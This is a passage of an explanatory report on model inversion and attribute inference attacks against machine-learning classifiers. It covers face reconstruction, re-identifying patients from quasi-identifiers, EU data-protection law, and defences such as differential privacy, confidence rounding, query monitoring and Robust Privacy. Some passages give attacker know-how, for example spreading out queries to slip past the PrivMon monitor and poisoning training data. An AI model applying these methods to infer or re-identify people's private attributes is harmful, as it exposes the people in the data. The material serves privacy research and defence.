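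The changes don't always help the attacker. On CelebA with this network, negative label smoothing protected the model almost as well as before. When Smith and colleagues applied the same changes to IF-GMI on FaceScrub, the attack improved against only three of the 13 models, but one of those was trained with negative label smoothing, and the success rate against it rose from 8.7% to 53.2%. An attacker would have to find the right settings for each target, but a developer can't rely on the attacker failing to find them.

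Ho and colleagues' criticism applies here too, since a more aggressive search might just be better at fooling the judge. Smith and colleagues partly check for this by scoring the same pictures with a second judge, which they trained to resist small misleading changes to images.

| Training method | Usual judge | Robust judge |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% → 96.9% | 46.3% → 76.4% |
| Negative label smoothing | 10.5% → 69.2% | 6.9% → 47.6% |
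| Trap-MID | 40.1% → 87.3% | 23.2% → 65.5% |
| Adversarial training, strong | 43.0% → 63.2% | 90.1% → 96.0% |

The large increases appear with both judges. The absolute rates are much less certain, because the original attack on the strongly adversarially trained model scored 43% with one judge and 90% with the other on the same pictures. Smith and colleagues treat neither judge as correct and didn't use human judges.

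Standard tests can therefore overstate the danger if the judge accepts faces that people wouldn't recognise, and understate it if a better search would have found more.

### Privacy against robustness

The most resistant model in Smith and colleagues' table, which uses anti-adversarial training, has a serious weakness. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) built the model in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* to test why some defences work.

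An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a model give the wrong answer. A robust model withstands such changes. A classifier can recognise Anna by visible features, such as the shape of her nose, or by faint pixel patterns that help prediction but mean nothing to a person. Small changes easily destroy the faint patterns, so a robust model has to depend more on visible features. An attacker needs those same features to reconstruct a recognisable picture.

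Torp and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on ordinary and adversarial photographs almost perfectly predicted how much it leaked. This was true of undefended models and of models defended with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI. Once they took robustness into account, accuracy on ordinary photographs added little or nothing to the prediction.

They then tested the explanation directly by training ten networks, half of them randomly chosen to learn the faint patterns. Reconstruction succeeded 84% of the time against the ordinary networks and 6.5% of the time against those that learned the faint patterns. This is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the features deliberately.

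The defence makes the model much more vulnerable to tiny changes in an image. In Smith and colleagues' tests on FaceScrub, an alteration about 400 times smaller than the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file cut the defended model's accuracy from 94.1% to 11.9%, while the undefended model's accuracy hardly changed. A face-recognition lock with this defence would protect its users' appearance but be extremely easy to fool. Smith and colleagues describe the method as an experimental tool, not a practical defence.

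They also tested whether the relationship holds for defences that Torp and colleagues had treated as exceptions. They fitted a formula to 16 models and used it to predict leakage from 32 others trained with different methods. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the predictions scored 0.60 with the original attack and usual judge, and 0.74 with the strongest attack and robust judge.

Part of that improvement may come from the judge. A robust judge uses the same kind of features as robust models, so it may give higher scores to pictures recovered from those models. But Struppek and colleagues found a similar pattern without reconstructing any faces. Their attack on cropped FaceScrub photographs inferred gender correctly 93.1% of the time from ordinary models and 96.6% from robust ones, even though the robust models were worse at recognising people.

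### A likeness, a copy or a generic face

Attack accuracy doesn't show whether a successful reconstruction is a copy of a training photograph, a new picture that resembles the person, or a plausible face whose details come mostly from the generator.

Torp and colleagues' experiments make copying an unlikely explanation for most successful attacks. The researchers deleted 97.8% of the pixels in every training photograph, leaving just enough for a network to learn to recognise people, and trained a model on what remained. The attack still succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 63% for a model of similar accuracy trained on the complete photographs. The attacker can't have copied the deleted pixels, because the model never received them. Instead, the model provided enough information to point towards the right person, and the generator filled in the rest of the face.

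They also trained a network on photographs with randomly shuffled names. It memorised 99.6% of the labels, but the attack failed, so memorisation alone isn't enough for this kind of attack. The result doesn't show that memorised photographs are safe, because each shuffled name was attached to photographs of many people, which left no single face to recover. Another attack might still extract individual photographs.

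Zhang and colleagues' results with differential privacy also suggest that the attack recovers classes more than individual images. They used handwritten digits because they couldn't train a useful face classifier with this protection. Even with a very strict limit on how much any one image could affect the model, the attack did better than filling in the missing parts of a digit without the model. Under such a limit, the model can still learn what a 7 looks like from many images of 7s.

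The generator's contribution matters most for ordinary traits. A reconstructed face always has some hairstyle, age and pose, whether or not the model contains any information about them. Pose usually varies between photographs of the same person, so there may be no correct pose to recover. Struppek and colleagues found that the Plug & Play Attack identified gender perfectly but was much worse than their own attack at detecting glasses. They suspect that glasses were too rare in the generator's training photographs.

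In the most extreme example, Ho and colleagues tested IF-GMI with a generator trained on faces in works of art. The usual judge accepted 72.5% of the results, but Gemini accepted 1.6%.

*Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey, concludes that no single measure can establish that an inversion succeeded. A useful test for ordinary traits would compare each one with what the generator produces without the target model, as Zhang and colleagues did, and repeat the attack from different starting points. If Anna has glasses in nearly every reconstruction but few faces the generator produces on its own have them, the glasses probably come from the target model. Glasses that appear in only one reconstruction may not belong to any real person.

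## What harm follows if the recovered attribute is not sensitive?

A non-sensitive attribute can help an attacker identify the person behind an anonymous record, or guess something that person wants to keep private. Sometimes it does harm by itself, as when a violent ex-partner learns someone's postcode. But few people would mind much if a stranger learned only that they were 52 or divorced, so the harm mostly depends on what the attacker can do with the information.

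### Putting a name to a record

In attribute inference, the attacker usually already knows whose record it is. Re-identification matters when an attack produces records without names, as Ferry and colleagues' attack on random forests did. The attacker then looks for the same combination of quasi-identifiers on a list with names, such as an electoral roll. If only one person on the list matches, the attacker can attach that name to the rest of the record, including the diagnosis.

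Suppose the hospital's town has 24,000 people in 12 postcodes, and an attacker has reconstructed patient 6's row. The table shows how many residents fit the description as the attacker adds each attribute. That number depends heavily on how precisely the attacker knows the patient's age.

| Attributes used | Age group (45–59) | Age in years (52) | Full date of birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age or date of birth | 4,800 | 300 | 2 |
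| … and sex | 2,400 | 150 | 1 |
| … and postcode | 200 | 12 | 1 |
| … and marital status | 20 | 1 | 1 |

An attacker who knows the man's age in years, sex and postcode still has 12 candidates. Adding his marital status, which hardly anyone thinks of as identifying, leaves only one. If the attacker knows his age group instead of his exact age, 20 divorced men remain. The forest attack would give a result closer to this second case, because it can only place an age between two thresholds.

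Golob, Pentyala and De Cock's *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (2026) cites two well-known estimates for the United States. Latanya Sweeney estimated from 1990 census data that 87% of Americans have a unique combination of ZIP code, sex and date of birth, though she did not re-identify them all. Luc Rocher and colleagues estimated that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to re-identify 99.98% of Americans. Philippe Golle repeated Sweeney's exercise with the 2000 census and got 63%, which fell to about 0.2% when he replaced the full date of birth with the year.

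These estimates assume that the attacker has the right values, but model inversion produces guesses. If each of four guessed attributes has an independent 90% chance of being right, all four are right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A row with the wrong postcode may match nobody, or it may match the wrong man and attribute patient 6's diabetes to him.

### From an ordinary fact to a sensitive one

An inference chain doesn't need a list of names. The attacker recovers an ordinary attribute and uses it to predict a more private one.

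In the census data that Mehnaz and colleagues used for training, 25% of people earned more than $50,000. Among married people it was 45%, and among single people 7%. Learning for certain that someone is married therefore raises the chance that they are a high earner from 25% to 45%. But suppose the attacker's information about marriage is right only 70% of the time, for married and single people alike. If the attacker's guess is "married", the chance of a high income is

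$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.215 + 0.3 \times 0.034}{0.7 \times 0.480 + 0.3 \times 0.520} \approx 0.33$$

where 0.215 and 0.034 are the shares of all people who are married high earners and single high earners, and 0.480 and 0.520 are the shares who are married and single. More than half of the gain has disappeared. Mehnaz and colleagues' attackers couldn't have used this chain anyway, since they needed a person's income to guess whether the person was married.

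Golob and colleagues measured how well people's other attributes predict private ones. Their study grew out of a 2025 NIST challenge, which their team won. They attacked released data rather than a trained model. In this setting, the data holder publishes either a synthetic table, whose invented records imitate the real ones, or a table of real records with some values removed or swapped. The attacker knows some of a real person's quasi-identifiers and tries to fill in the rest of the record. The usual method is to train a classifier on the published table and apply it to the person, which is the simplest form of inference chain.

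Their score gives more credit for getting rare values right. It works out to the average recall over all the values an attribute can take:

$$R = \frac{100}{C}\sum_{v} \text{recall}(v)$$

where $C$ is the number of values. Always guessing the most common value scores $100/C$, which is 50 for a yes-or-no attribute. The table gives the results for a neural network that knew every attribute except the target. The last column follows from the published gap between people whose records were in the original data and people whose records were not.

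| Target attribute | People in the data | People outside the data |
|---|---|---|
| Sex (census) | 80.6 | 79.3 |
| High income (census) | 71.8 | 69.0 |
| High blood pressure (health survey) | 65.2 | 62.3 |
| Diabetes (health survey) | 60.2 | 55.2 |
| Stroke (health survey) | 57.5 | 53.4 |

The inference to income is fairly strong, but the inference to diabetes is weak, even though the attacker knew about the person's blood pressure and strokes. For example, suppose 20% of the population has diabetes, and the attacker correctly classifies 55% of people with it and 55% of people without it. Only about 23% of the people the attacker flags will have diabetes. These scores are averages over many ways of producing the published table, including some that add a lot of noise, so the less protective tables leaked more.

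People outside the data were almost as exposed as people in it, at least for sex and income, though for some tables being in the data increased exposure. Golob and colleagues compared two programs that generate synthetic data, Synthpop and TabDDPM, with income as the target. The scores for Synthpop were 72.1 for people outside the data and 73.7 for people in it. For TabDDPM they were 72.9 and 86.4, which suggests that it had memorised some of its records.

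### Which known attributes help most?

Golob and colleagues also varied what the attacker knew about each person. On the Adult census data, random guessing scored 11.5 over the hidden attributes. An attacker using a random forest scored 12.5 with three known attributes, 28.0 with six (age, sex, race, native country, education and marital status) and 30.7 with ten. Most of the improvement came from increasing the known attributes from three to six.

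Which attributes the attacker knew mattered as well as how many. On a different set of hidden attributes, an attacker who knew six facts about employment, working hours and similar behaviour scored 27.8, compared with 24.2 for one who knew the six demographic facts. In the health survey, demographic facts were more useful, and knowing 16 attributes instead of four raised the score by only 1.6 points. So a data holder can't estimate the risk by counting the columns an attacker might know.

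These scores are also not success rates for model inversion. A published table shows how every column relates to every other, while a model that predicts readmission mainly captures how each column relates to readmission. Such a model may contain little about the link between, say, education and income. The results are better evidence of how useful quasi-identifiers can be to an attacker who has a good source of population patterns, which might also be ordinary public statistics.

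### The case that the danger is overstated

Domingo-Ferrer argues that most privacy attacks on models would achieve much less in the real world than the research suggests. In the example, an attacker named Alice wants to know whether her neighbour Neil's record was in the training data, and what his income is. Domingo-Ferrer starts with membership inference, which an attacker can also use to infer attributes, as Yeom and colleagues did.

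Neil can deny a match unless the training data cover the whole population. Alice may find a record with his age, sex and postcode, but it could belong to someone else who shares them. In the example town, 12 men aged 52 live in patient 6's postcode. If the training data contain one matching record and each of the 12 is equally likely to be its owner, there is an 8% chance that it belongs to patient 6. Statistical offices have long relied on this uncertainty when publishing a sample of a census instead of all of it. If the data cover everyone, Alice can be sure that Neil is in them without an attack.

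If several records match what Alice knows about Neil and their incomes differ widely, she can't tell which income is his. Data holders can enforce this variety with *l*-diversity, a rule that every group of records with the same quasi-identifiers must contain enough different values of the confidential attribute.

Reconstructing whole records by testing every possibility quickly becomes impractical. If attribute $i$ can take $|A_i|$ values, the attacker has to run

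$$\prod_{i=1}^{d} |A_i|$$

membership attacks. The hospital's original table has four age groups, two sexes, three postcodes, four marital statuses and two diagnoses, which makes 192 possible records. With 80 ages, 1,000 postcodes and 100 diagnoses, there would be 64 million. The best membership attacks also require the attacker to train several extra models. Domingo-Ferrer compares the search to guessing a cryptographic key, which is infeasible at 64 bits, or about 18 billion billion possibilities.

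An attacker can avoid that search by reconstructing a record some other way, but then cannot objectively test whether the result is real. Researchers can compare it with the training data, which a real attacker doesn't have. Attacks that use gradients also require the attacker to observe the training, which mostly restricts them to joint training between organisations. Domingo-Ferrer concludes that defences that greatly reduce accuracy may often be unnecessary.

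The critique concedes that if everyone in the training data has the same illness, membership alone reveals it, even if the data have no column for the illness. For example, anyone whose record was in the warfarin model's training data was taking a blood thinner. Domingo-Ferrer also accepts that small tables with few possible values are easier to reconstruct, and that unusual combinations of values are more sensitive and less likely to be among an attacker's first guesses.

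### Does deniability protect anyone?

Deniability gets weaker with each attribute the attacker recovers. Patient 6 could be any of 12 men until the attacker learns that he is divorced. After that, he is the only person in the town who fits, so a correct record must be his, however small the hospital's sample was. Deniability therefore depends on the probability that a record which is unique in the data is also unique in the population. Domingo-Ferrer notes that this probability falls as the sample gets smaller. Rocher and colleagues designed their method to estimate it for incomplete datasets, and their 99.98% figure directly challenges the idea that sampling protects people whose records have many attributes. An attacker may also have outside knowledge. A neighbour who saw patient 6 go into hospital can rule out most of the other 11 men.

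Domingo-Ferrer's standard is also strict, since it requires Alice to learn Neil's income "unequivocally". Many people would act on a probable guess. If nine of the 12 matching men have diabetes, no one can be certain that a particular man has it, but an insurer could still charge all 12 more. An employer who rejects an applicant because of a 75% chance of illness harms the applicant even if the guess is wrong.

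The argument about search applies to attackers who test records one at a time, but several successful attacks work differently. For example, Ferry and colleagues' attack on the Adult data recovered whole records from the random forest's stored counts, without testing the roughly one million possible records.

Some attacks also let the attacker verify the recovered value. Mao and colleagues, whose attack uses published counts, first use a solver to find a value of the sensitive attribute that fits every count. They then forbid that value and run the solver again. If no solution remains, the value must be correct. But this proof relies on the attacker knowing that the target is in the data and that nobody else there has the same non-sensitive attributes, and Domingo-Ferrer doubts an attacker would know this. The attack also predates the current published version of his critique and wasn't designed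 to answer it.

The critique is most convincing for a black-box attacker who tries to match a nameless record from a model trained on a small sample. It is much less convincing for inference chains, which don't require a match and work whether or not Neil was in the training data. But imputation may work just as well as a chain, without needing the model.

### What the law protects

EU law protects ordinary attributes. Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so it covers patient 6's age and marital status as long as someone could link them to him. Under Recital 26, that depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use, given their cost, the time they take and the available technology. Whether the GDPR applies at all can therefore depend on whether he can be re-identified. Article 9 adds stricter rules for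 special categories such as health data.

Ordinary personal data can get the stricter protection given to special category data if someone could infer a sensitive attribute from it. Case C-184/20 concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests. The national ethics commission published these declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that publishing a partner's name counts as processing special category data, because the name can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation.

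The court didn't say how reliable a deduction has to be. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, it held that orders for non-prescription medicines are health data even though customers may be buying for someone else, so the deduction doesn't have to be certain. But neither case involved a statistical prediction like the one for diabetes, which was barely better than chance. If any correlation were enough, almost every attribute would be special category data.

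In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. A model can count as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data, or obtain such data through queries. The board includes probabilistic extraction in this test, so Neil's ability to deny a match wouldn't be enough to make a model anonymous. It expects regulators to judge each model separately, and its list of attacks to test against includes attribute inference, model inversion and reconstruction. Domingo-Ferrer's complaint that EU rules treat releasing a model as comparable to releasing its data therefore overstates the board's position in this opinion.

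The board's test is about people in the training data, so a model could pass it and still help an attacker make inferences about everyone else. Once the attacker applies such an inference to a named person, the result is personal data in the attacker's hands, and the GDPR applies to what an insurer or employer does with it. That gives the person some rights against a company but little protection from a curious neighbour.

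These definitions may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that would have made the definition of personal data depend on who holds the data. A table of patients with codes in place of names would be personal data for the hospital that can link the codes to names, but not necessarily for a company that can't. The EU's privacy regulators objected, and the member states opposed the change from February 2026, according to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

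The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. It keeps the current definition but adds wording on when a person counts as identifiable and on pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). It also adds safeguards to a proposed exception that would let organisations process sensitive data when they develop or operate AI systems. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

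The wording on pseudonymisation could matter as much as the definition. Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, describes a September draft under which pseudonymised data would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. A company's duties under such a rule would depend partly on whether it could re-identify people from the data it holds.

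The European Parliament still has to agree its position before negotiations on a final text can begin. Rudl reported in October that the position was due in February 2027, but *Digital Omnibus*, published in December by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, says that a split in the Parliament's largest political group has paused its talks. The existing definitions apply until the Parliament and the member states adopt a final text.

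## Which defences protect attributes nobody marked as sensitive?

Some defences treat every attribute alike, so they can protect one that nobody marked as sensitive. None of them stops every attack, and patterns that hold across the population are especially hard to hide. Other defences need someone to name the attribute to protect. If a hospital names "diagnosis", these defences do little to stop a colleague from inferring marital status.

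### Leaving the attribute out

The simplest defence is to train the model without the attribute. If the hospital's model has no marital status column, the colleague can't compare its predictions for "married" and "not married".

But the colleague can still use anything else linked to marital status. High earners are more likely to be married whether or not an income model uses marital status. Other columns can also act as proxies that contain much of the same information, like the "relationship" column that Mehnaz and colleagues deleted. Aalmoes and colleagues' attack can infer race or sex even from a model that used neither.

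The hospital could delete the proxies too, but age, sex and job are all clues to marital status, and the model probably needs some of them to predict readmission. How much accuracy the model loses depends on how much it relied on the deleted columns. Deletion also can't protect every attribute, because the model needs some inputs to make predictions.

### Choosing its place in a decision tree

In their 2015 paper, Fredrikson and colleagues changed the training program so that a decision tree could use the target attribute, whether someone had cheated on a partner, only at a chosen level. They then trained trees for each level on random samples of the steak survey.

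The white-box attack failed more often when the question about cheating was near the top or bottom of the tree. With the question at the very top, the attack was only about one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. That placement also gave the most accurate predictions of how people like their steak, so in this test the defence did not reduce the model's accuracy.

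Even when the gain in accuracy is small, the breach can be serious, as it was for the 12 people whom the original white-box attack exposed. The defence also can't cover many attributes at once, because a tree has only one top question. If that question is about cheating, questions about age and marital status have to go lower in the tree.

### Balancing the groups

*Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* describes a defence against attackers who pick out the most exposed groups. Such attackers look for groups in which the target attribute and the outcome are strongly correlated, so the defence makes the correlations equal:

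1. Measure the correlation between the target attribute and the outcome in each group.
2. Find the group with the weakest correlation.
3. Drop records from the other groups until their correlations match it.
4. Retrain the model on what remains.

Suppose the hospital wants to protect marital status, and that in its records for 100 men and 100 women, marital status predicts readmission much better for women than for men.

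| Group | Married, not readmitted | Married, readmitted | Single, not readmitted | Single, readmitted | Correlation (size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 0.2 |
| Women before | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.6 |
| Women after | 15 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 0.2 |

The hospital has to drop half of the women's records. In the real test, on 2019 census data grouped by sex, the researchers kept two thirds of the data. The gap in attack accuracy between the sexes fell from 12.5 to 2.1 percentage points for the confidence-based attack and from 15.0 to 3.6 for the label-only attack. The model's own accuracy changed by less than one point for either sex.

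They also tried two other methods. One penalised the model during training for revealing information about the target attribute, but it closed the gap only at settings that made the model's predictions much worse. The other was a fairness constraint, which requires similar error rates across groups. It narrowed the gap in the confidence-based attack by only about one point, and the model's accuracy for women fell from 78.2% to 70.3%.

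Balancing 51 groups, one for each state and Washington, DC, was harder. The confidence-based attack's accuracy on the most exposed group fell from 73.8% to 62.9%, with no loss in the model's accuracy. Before the defence, the same attack was 62.6% accurate on the whole population, compared with 50% for random guessing. The defence removed most of the advantage of targeting the most exposed group, but the attack on the whole population remained about as accurate as before.

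It also requires the hospital to name both the target attribute and the groups. The researchers argue that balancing one set of groups will often help another. For example, if women are more exposed because many are nurses, balancing by occupation should help women too. But a dataset balanced for marital status can still have large differences between education or age groups.

### Rounding or hiding confidence scores

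A service can round its confidence scores, or return only a label, without deciding which attributes matter. How much this helps depends on whether the label changes when the attacker changes the target attribute. The table shows three of the hospital's patients, including a new invented one, patient 12.

| Patient | Prediction with "married" | Prediction with "not married" | Do the predictions still differ after rounding to 0.05? | Do the labels differ? |
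|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | not readmitted, 0.55 | readmitted, 0.73 | yes | yes |
| 7 | not readmitted, 0.88 | not readmitted, 0.81 | yes, 0.90 and 0.80 | no |
| 12 | not readmitted, 0.91 | not readmitted, 0.89 | no, both 0.90 | no |

Rounding protects only patient 12. Hiding the scores protects patient 7 as well, at least from a direct comparison. Neither protects patient 6, because the label changes with his marital status and the hospital can't hide the label without making the model useless.

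Label-only attacks rely on cases like patient 6. Mehnaz and colleagues' version learns from those cases to guess about everyone else, including patient 7. Without the confidence scores, their results barely changed for marital status but changed more for age group.

The evidence from face reconstruction is similar. Rounding confidence scores stopped the black-box attack of 2015, but later attacks worked without scores. *PrivMon* (Ko, Yang and colleagues, 2023) cites a label-only attack that reconstructed faces with a success rate of 75.7%, about seven percentage points below the best white-box attack at the time.

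Rounding or hiding confidence scores leaves the predicted labels unchanged but removes information that honest users may need. A doctor who sees only "readmitted" can't tell a strong prediction from a weak one. In *Defending Against Neural Network Model Inversion Attacks via Data Poisoning*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024) instead defend against image reconstruction by making small changes to the scores while keeping the top label, so the defence doesn't affect attacks that use only the label.

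### Watching for suspicious queries

Many attacks send the model long runs of similar queries. Ko and colleagues' system, PrivMon, looks for these runs. It uses a neural network to summarise each submitted image, compares the summary with those of the last 5,000 queries, and rejects the query if it is too close to its nearest matches. The model's accuracy stays the same because the model doesn't change, but PrivMon may sometimes reject an innocent user's query.

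PrivMon reduced the success rate of a label-only attack on face classifiers from 65% to 10% on one set of celebrity photographs and from 89% to 12% on another. It wrongly rejected at most 0.1% of innocent queries in these tests.

An attacker who knows about the system can spread similar queries out. Ko and colleagues tried this with membership inference by mixing queries about many targets, and on one dataset 98% of the malicious queries got through. Comparing each query with the last 100,000 instead of the last 5,000 brought the attack's success back almost to chance, but the system then rejected 5% of innocent queries.

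Spreading out a long attack takes time. Ko and colleagues calculate that if a service receives a million queries a day, an attacker who needs 50,000 queries and sends only one in every 5,000 the service receives would take 250 days. But inferring whether someone is married takes two queries, which the curious colleague could send just over seven minutes apart at the same rate.

Ko and colleagues tested only images, and false alarms could be a bigger problem with tables. A good comparison program rarely rates photographs of two different people as similar, but patients 3 and 10 in the hospital's table differ only in their postcodes. A monitor strict enough to catch the colleague's pair of queries might also wrongly reject a query about one of these patients. The monitor also couldn't detect queries to a copy of the model that the attacker had downloaded.

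### Limiting the influence of new records

Hidano and colleagues' attacks used fake records to change what a model learned. A defender can resist them by limiting how much any new record can change the model, for example by rejecting extreme values or capping how many ratings one account can submit. This limits the attacker whichever attribute they want to infer.

In the made-up regression that illustrated the attack, a service that accepted only ordinary values would have forced the attacker to add 100 times as many fake records. This restriction also reduces the influence of real but unusual patients, which could make the model worse for people like them.

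A cap on each record doesn't stop an attacker who adds many fake records that all stay within it. The fake users in Hidano and colleagues' experiments rated no more items than the average real user, and the attack still worked. An operator can also look for fake accounts, but the anomaly detector in that study missed more than half of the disguised ones on Foursquare. Neither measure helps against an attacker who uses the model without poisoning it.

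### What differential privacy guarantees

*Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* gives the standard definition of differential privacy, which limits any one record's influence. Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of models that the training program $M$ might produce. Then

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

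The number $\epsilon$, called the privacy budget, sets the strength of the limit, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. If we ignore $\delta$, adding patient 6's record can make any result at most 1.11 times as likely when $\epsilon = 0.1$, 2.7 times when $\epsilon = 1$, and about 22,000 times when $\epsilon = 10$. With $\epsilon = 10$, a result that has a 1-in-10,000 chance without his record could be almost certain with it.

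Developers usually meet the limit by adding random noise, either to the finished model's parameters or at each step of training. Neural networks generally need the second method, which also caps how much each record contributes to a step. The noise protects each record as a whole, so nobody has to decide whether age or diagnosis needs more protection. Noise can also protect released statistics, such as the counts in a random forest.

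Differential privacy's guarantee is per record, so it weakens when an attacker controls many records. If one fake account can change the odds by a factor of $e^{0.1}$, then 86 accounts together can change them by a factor of $e^{8.6}$, or more than 5,000. Differential privacy therefore makes poisoning harder but doesn't rule it out.

### Why it doesn't hide a population pattern

A model can satisfy differential privacy and still learn a pattern that thousands of people share, because the pattern doesn't depend on any one of them. Mehnaz and colleagues' training data included 8,773 high earners, of whom 7,565 were married and 1,208 were not. Suppose someone added random noise of about ten people to each count and published the results. Since each person is in only one count, the right kind of noise would give $\epsilon = 0.1$, a strict limit. But the published share of married high earners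 would still be about 86%, and an attacker would guess that any given high earner is married.

The guess works equally well on a high earner who never contributed a record. Jayaraman and Evans explain that differential privacy can limit the gap between an attack's accuracy on people in the training data and its accuracy on everyone else, but not how accurate the attack is on either group. Ko and colleagues similarly point out that hiding the presence of any one photograph doesn't hide the link between a name and a face that the model learned from the others.

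### What the tests of differential privacy found

Fredrikson and colleagues tested differential privacy on warfarin dosing in 2014. It prevented their attack only with a carefully chosen privacy budget. At budgets that prevented the attack, the noise made the recommended doses worse, which raised patients' risk of stroke, bleeding and death in simulated clinical trials.

*Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (2015) again measured the attack's success and the simulated harm to patients, using the same patient data. A better way of adding noise produced accurate models under much stricter privacy limits, but those models were also easier to invert. A model that recommends good doses has to reflect the link between genes and dose, and the attack uses that same link.

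A large $\epsilon$ doesn't always mean that a patient's own record is at high risk. *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) calculated a separate limit on how well an attacker could infer the VKORC1 gene from a warfarin model. With moderate noise added to the model's parameters, the attacker's advantage could be at most about 0.1, even though $\epsilon$ was still relatively high. This limit doesn't cover what the patient's dose itself reveals about the gene.

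*Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* has the closest test to the case of attributes nobody marked as sensitive. Its two datasets, one of images and one of purchases, had no attributes labelled private, so the researchers picked five at random and attacked each. They measured how much better the attack did on training records than on other records. The results below are for a logistic regression trained on the images, using the simplest way of adding up the privacy loss from each training step.

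| Privacy budget $\epsilon$ | Attack's advantage | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | about 1%, the same as random guessing |
| 1,000 | 0.093 | close to 15.5%, the accuracy without differential privacy |

At $\epsilon = 10$, the attack almost stopped working, but the model was also almost useless. More precise ways of adding up the privacy loss allowed nearly full accuracy at $\epsilon = 50$ by permitting less noise for the same $\epsilon$, so more information can leak in practice. The attack's advantage also doesn't measure leakage of population patterns.

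The loss of accuracy is much smaller for simpler tasks. The same study lists earlier models that predicted one of two outcomes from the Adult data and stayed highly accurate with $\epsilon$ as low as 0.2. But an accurate income model is likely to keep the link between income and marriage, so this protection would do little against the attack on marital status.

In 2022, Jayaraman and Evans tested their white-box attack on neural networks trained with differential privacy ($\epsilon = 1$). The defence didn't reduce the attack's success at finding Hispanic patients, or Asian people in the census data. In the census test with 5,000 known records, precision rose from 85% to 88%, and the average correlation between the ten neurons used by the attack and being Asian rose from 0.29 to 0.38. The researchers suggest that the noise may accidentally strengthen such correlations. The rise in precision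 is about the size of the variation between runs, so it is safer to conclude only that the defence didn't help.

### Keeping the prediction constant

Differential privacy hides a record's effect on the model. *Robust Privacy* proposes instead to hide which of several similar inputs produced a prediction. If every age from 46 to 58 gives the same label when a patient's other attributes stay fixed, an attacker who sees the label can't tell those ages apart.

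The method needs no retraining. When someone submits a record, the service makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs them all through the model, and returns the most common label. This smooths out small differences between inputs. If at least a share $p_A$ of noisy copies get the winning label and at most $p_B$ get any other single label, the prediction stays the same for every input within a distance

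$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose age is the only input, the noise has a standard deviation of five years, and 90% of the copies of a 52-year-old patient get "readmitted". Then $R$ is about 6.4 years, so every age from about 45.6 to 58.4 gets the same label.

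The service can only estimate $p_A$ and $p_B$ from a limited number of copies, so there is a small chance $\alpha$, which the researchers set to 1%, that the guarantee is wrong. An attacker choosing between two inputs inside the protected distance would then be right at most 50.5% of the time.

The test used 100,000 insurance records and a model that labels people as high-risk. The attacker knows everything about a person except their age and sees the label "high-risk". The attacker then tries different ages to find the youngest between 0 and 60 that still gets that label. The interval of possible ages runs from that age to 60. The results are for 5,000 noisy copies per query.

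| Noise | Median interval of possible ages | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.50 years | 100% |
| Medium | 27.73 years | 92.86% |
| Strong | 29.96 years | 84.21% |

Without the defence, the attacker could typically place a high-risk person's age between about 36 and 60. Strong noise lowered the bottom of that range to about 30. The extra six and a half years of uncertainty is a modest gain for a loss of almost 16 points in accuracy. The researchers note that their test understates the guarantee because it ignores ages above 60.

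The researchers call age the sensitive attribute, but the noise covers the other inputs too. The guarantee is less useful for yes-or-no attributes. If the model codes "single" as 0 and "married" as 1, a protected distance of 0.8 is less than the distance between them. The hospital would need much more noise to hide someone's marital status than to hide a few years of age.

### Robust Privacy against face reconstruction

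The second test used a label-only attack, which makes small changes to a face and checks whether the label changes. If the label stays constant nearby, the attacker can no longer tell from those changes how to adjust the face. The researchers compared the defence with differentially private training and with a service that sometimes returns a random wrong label.

| Defence | Model's accuracy | Attack's success |
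|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| Robust Privacy, weak noise | 100% | 44% |
| Robust Privacy, medium noise | 98.4% | 21% |
| Robust Privacy, slightly more noise | 95.0% | 17% |
| Robust Privacy, strong noise | 81.6% | 8% |
| Differentially private training, less noise | 97.3% | 44% |
| Differentially private training, more noise | 61.7% | 17% |
| Random wrong labels | 95.4% | 71% |

The strongest noise cut the attack's success rate to 4% but reduced accuracy further. The paper mainly compares Robust Privacy's 98.4% accuracy at 21% attack success with the 61.7% accuracy of differentially private training at 17%. When Robust Privacy also held attack success to 17%, its accuracy was 95.0%, still far higher than that of differentially private training.

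But the privacy budgets in this comparison ranged from about 3 million to 115 million, and the researchers acknowledge that the formal differential privacy guarantee has no practical meaning at that size. They argue that a smaller budget would mainly have made the model less accurate. The test shows that noise added to queries can stop this attack with less loss of accuracy than noise added during training.

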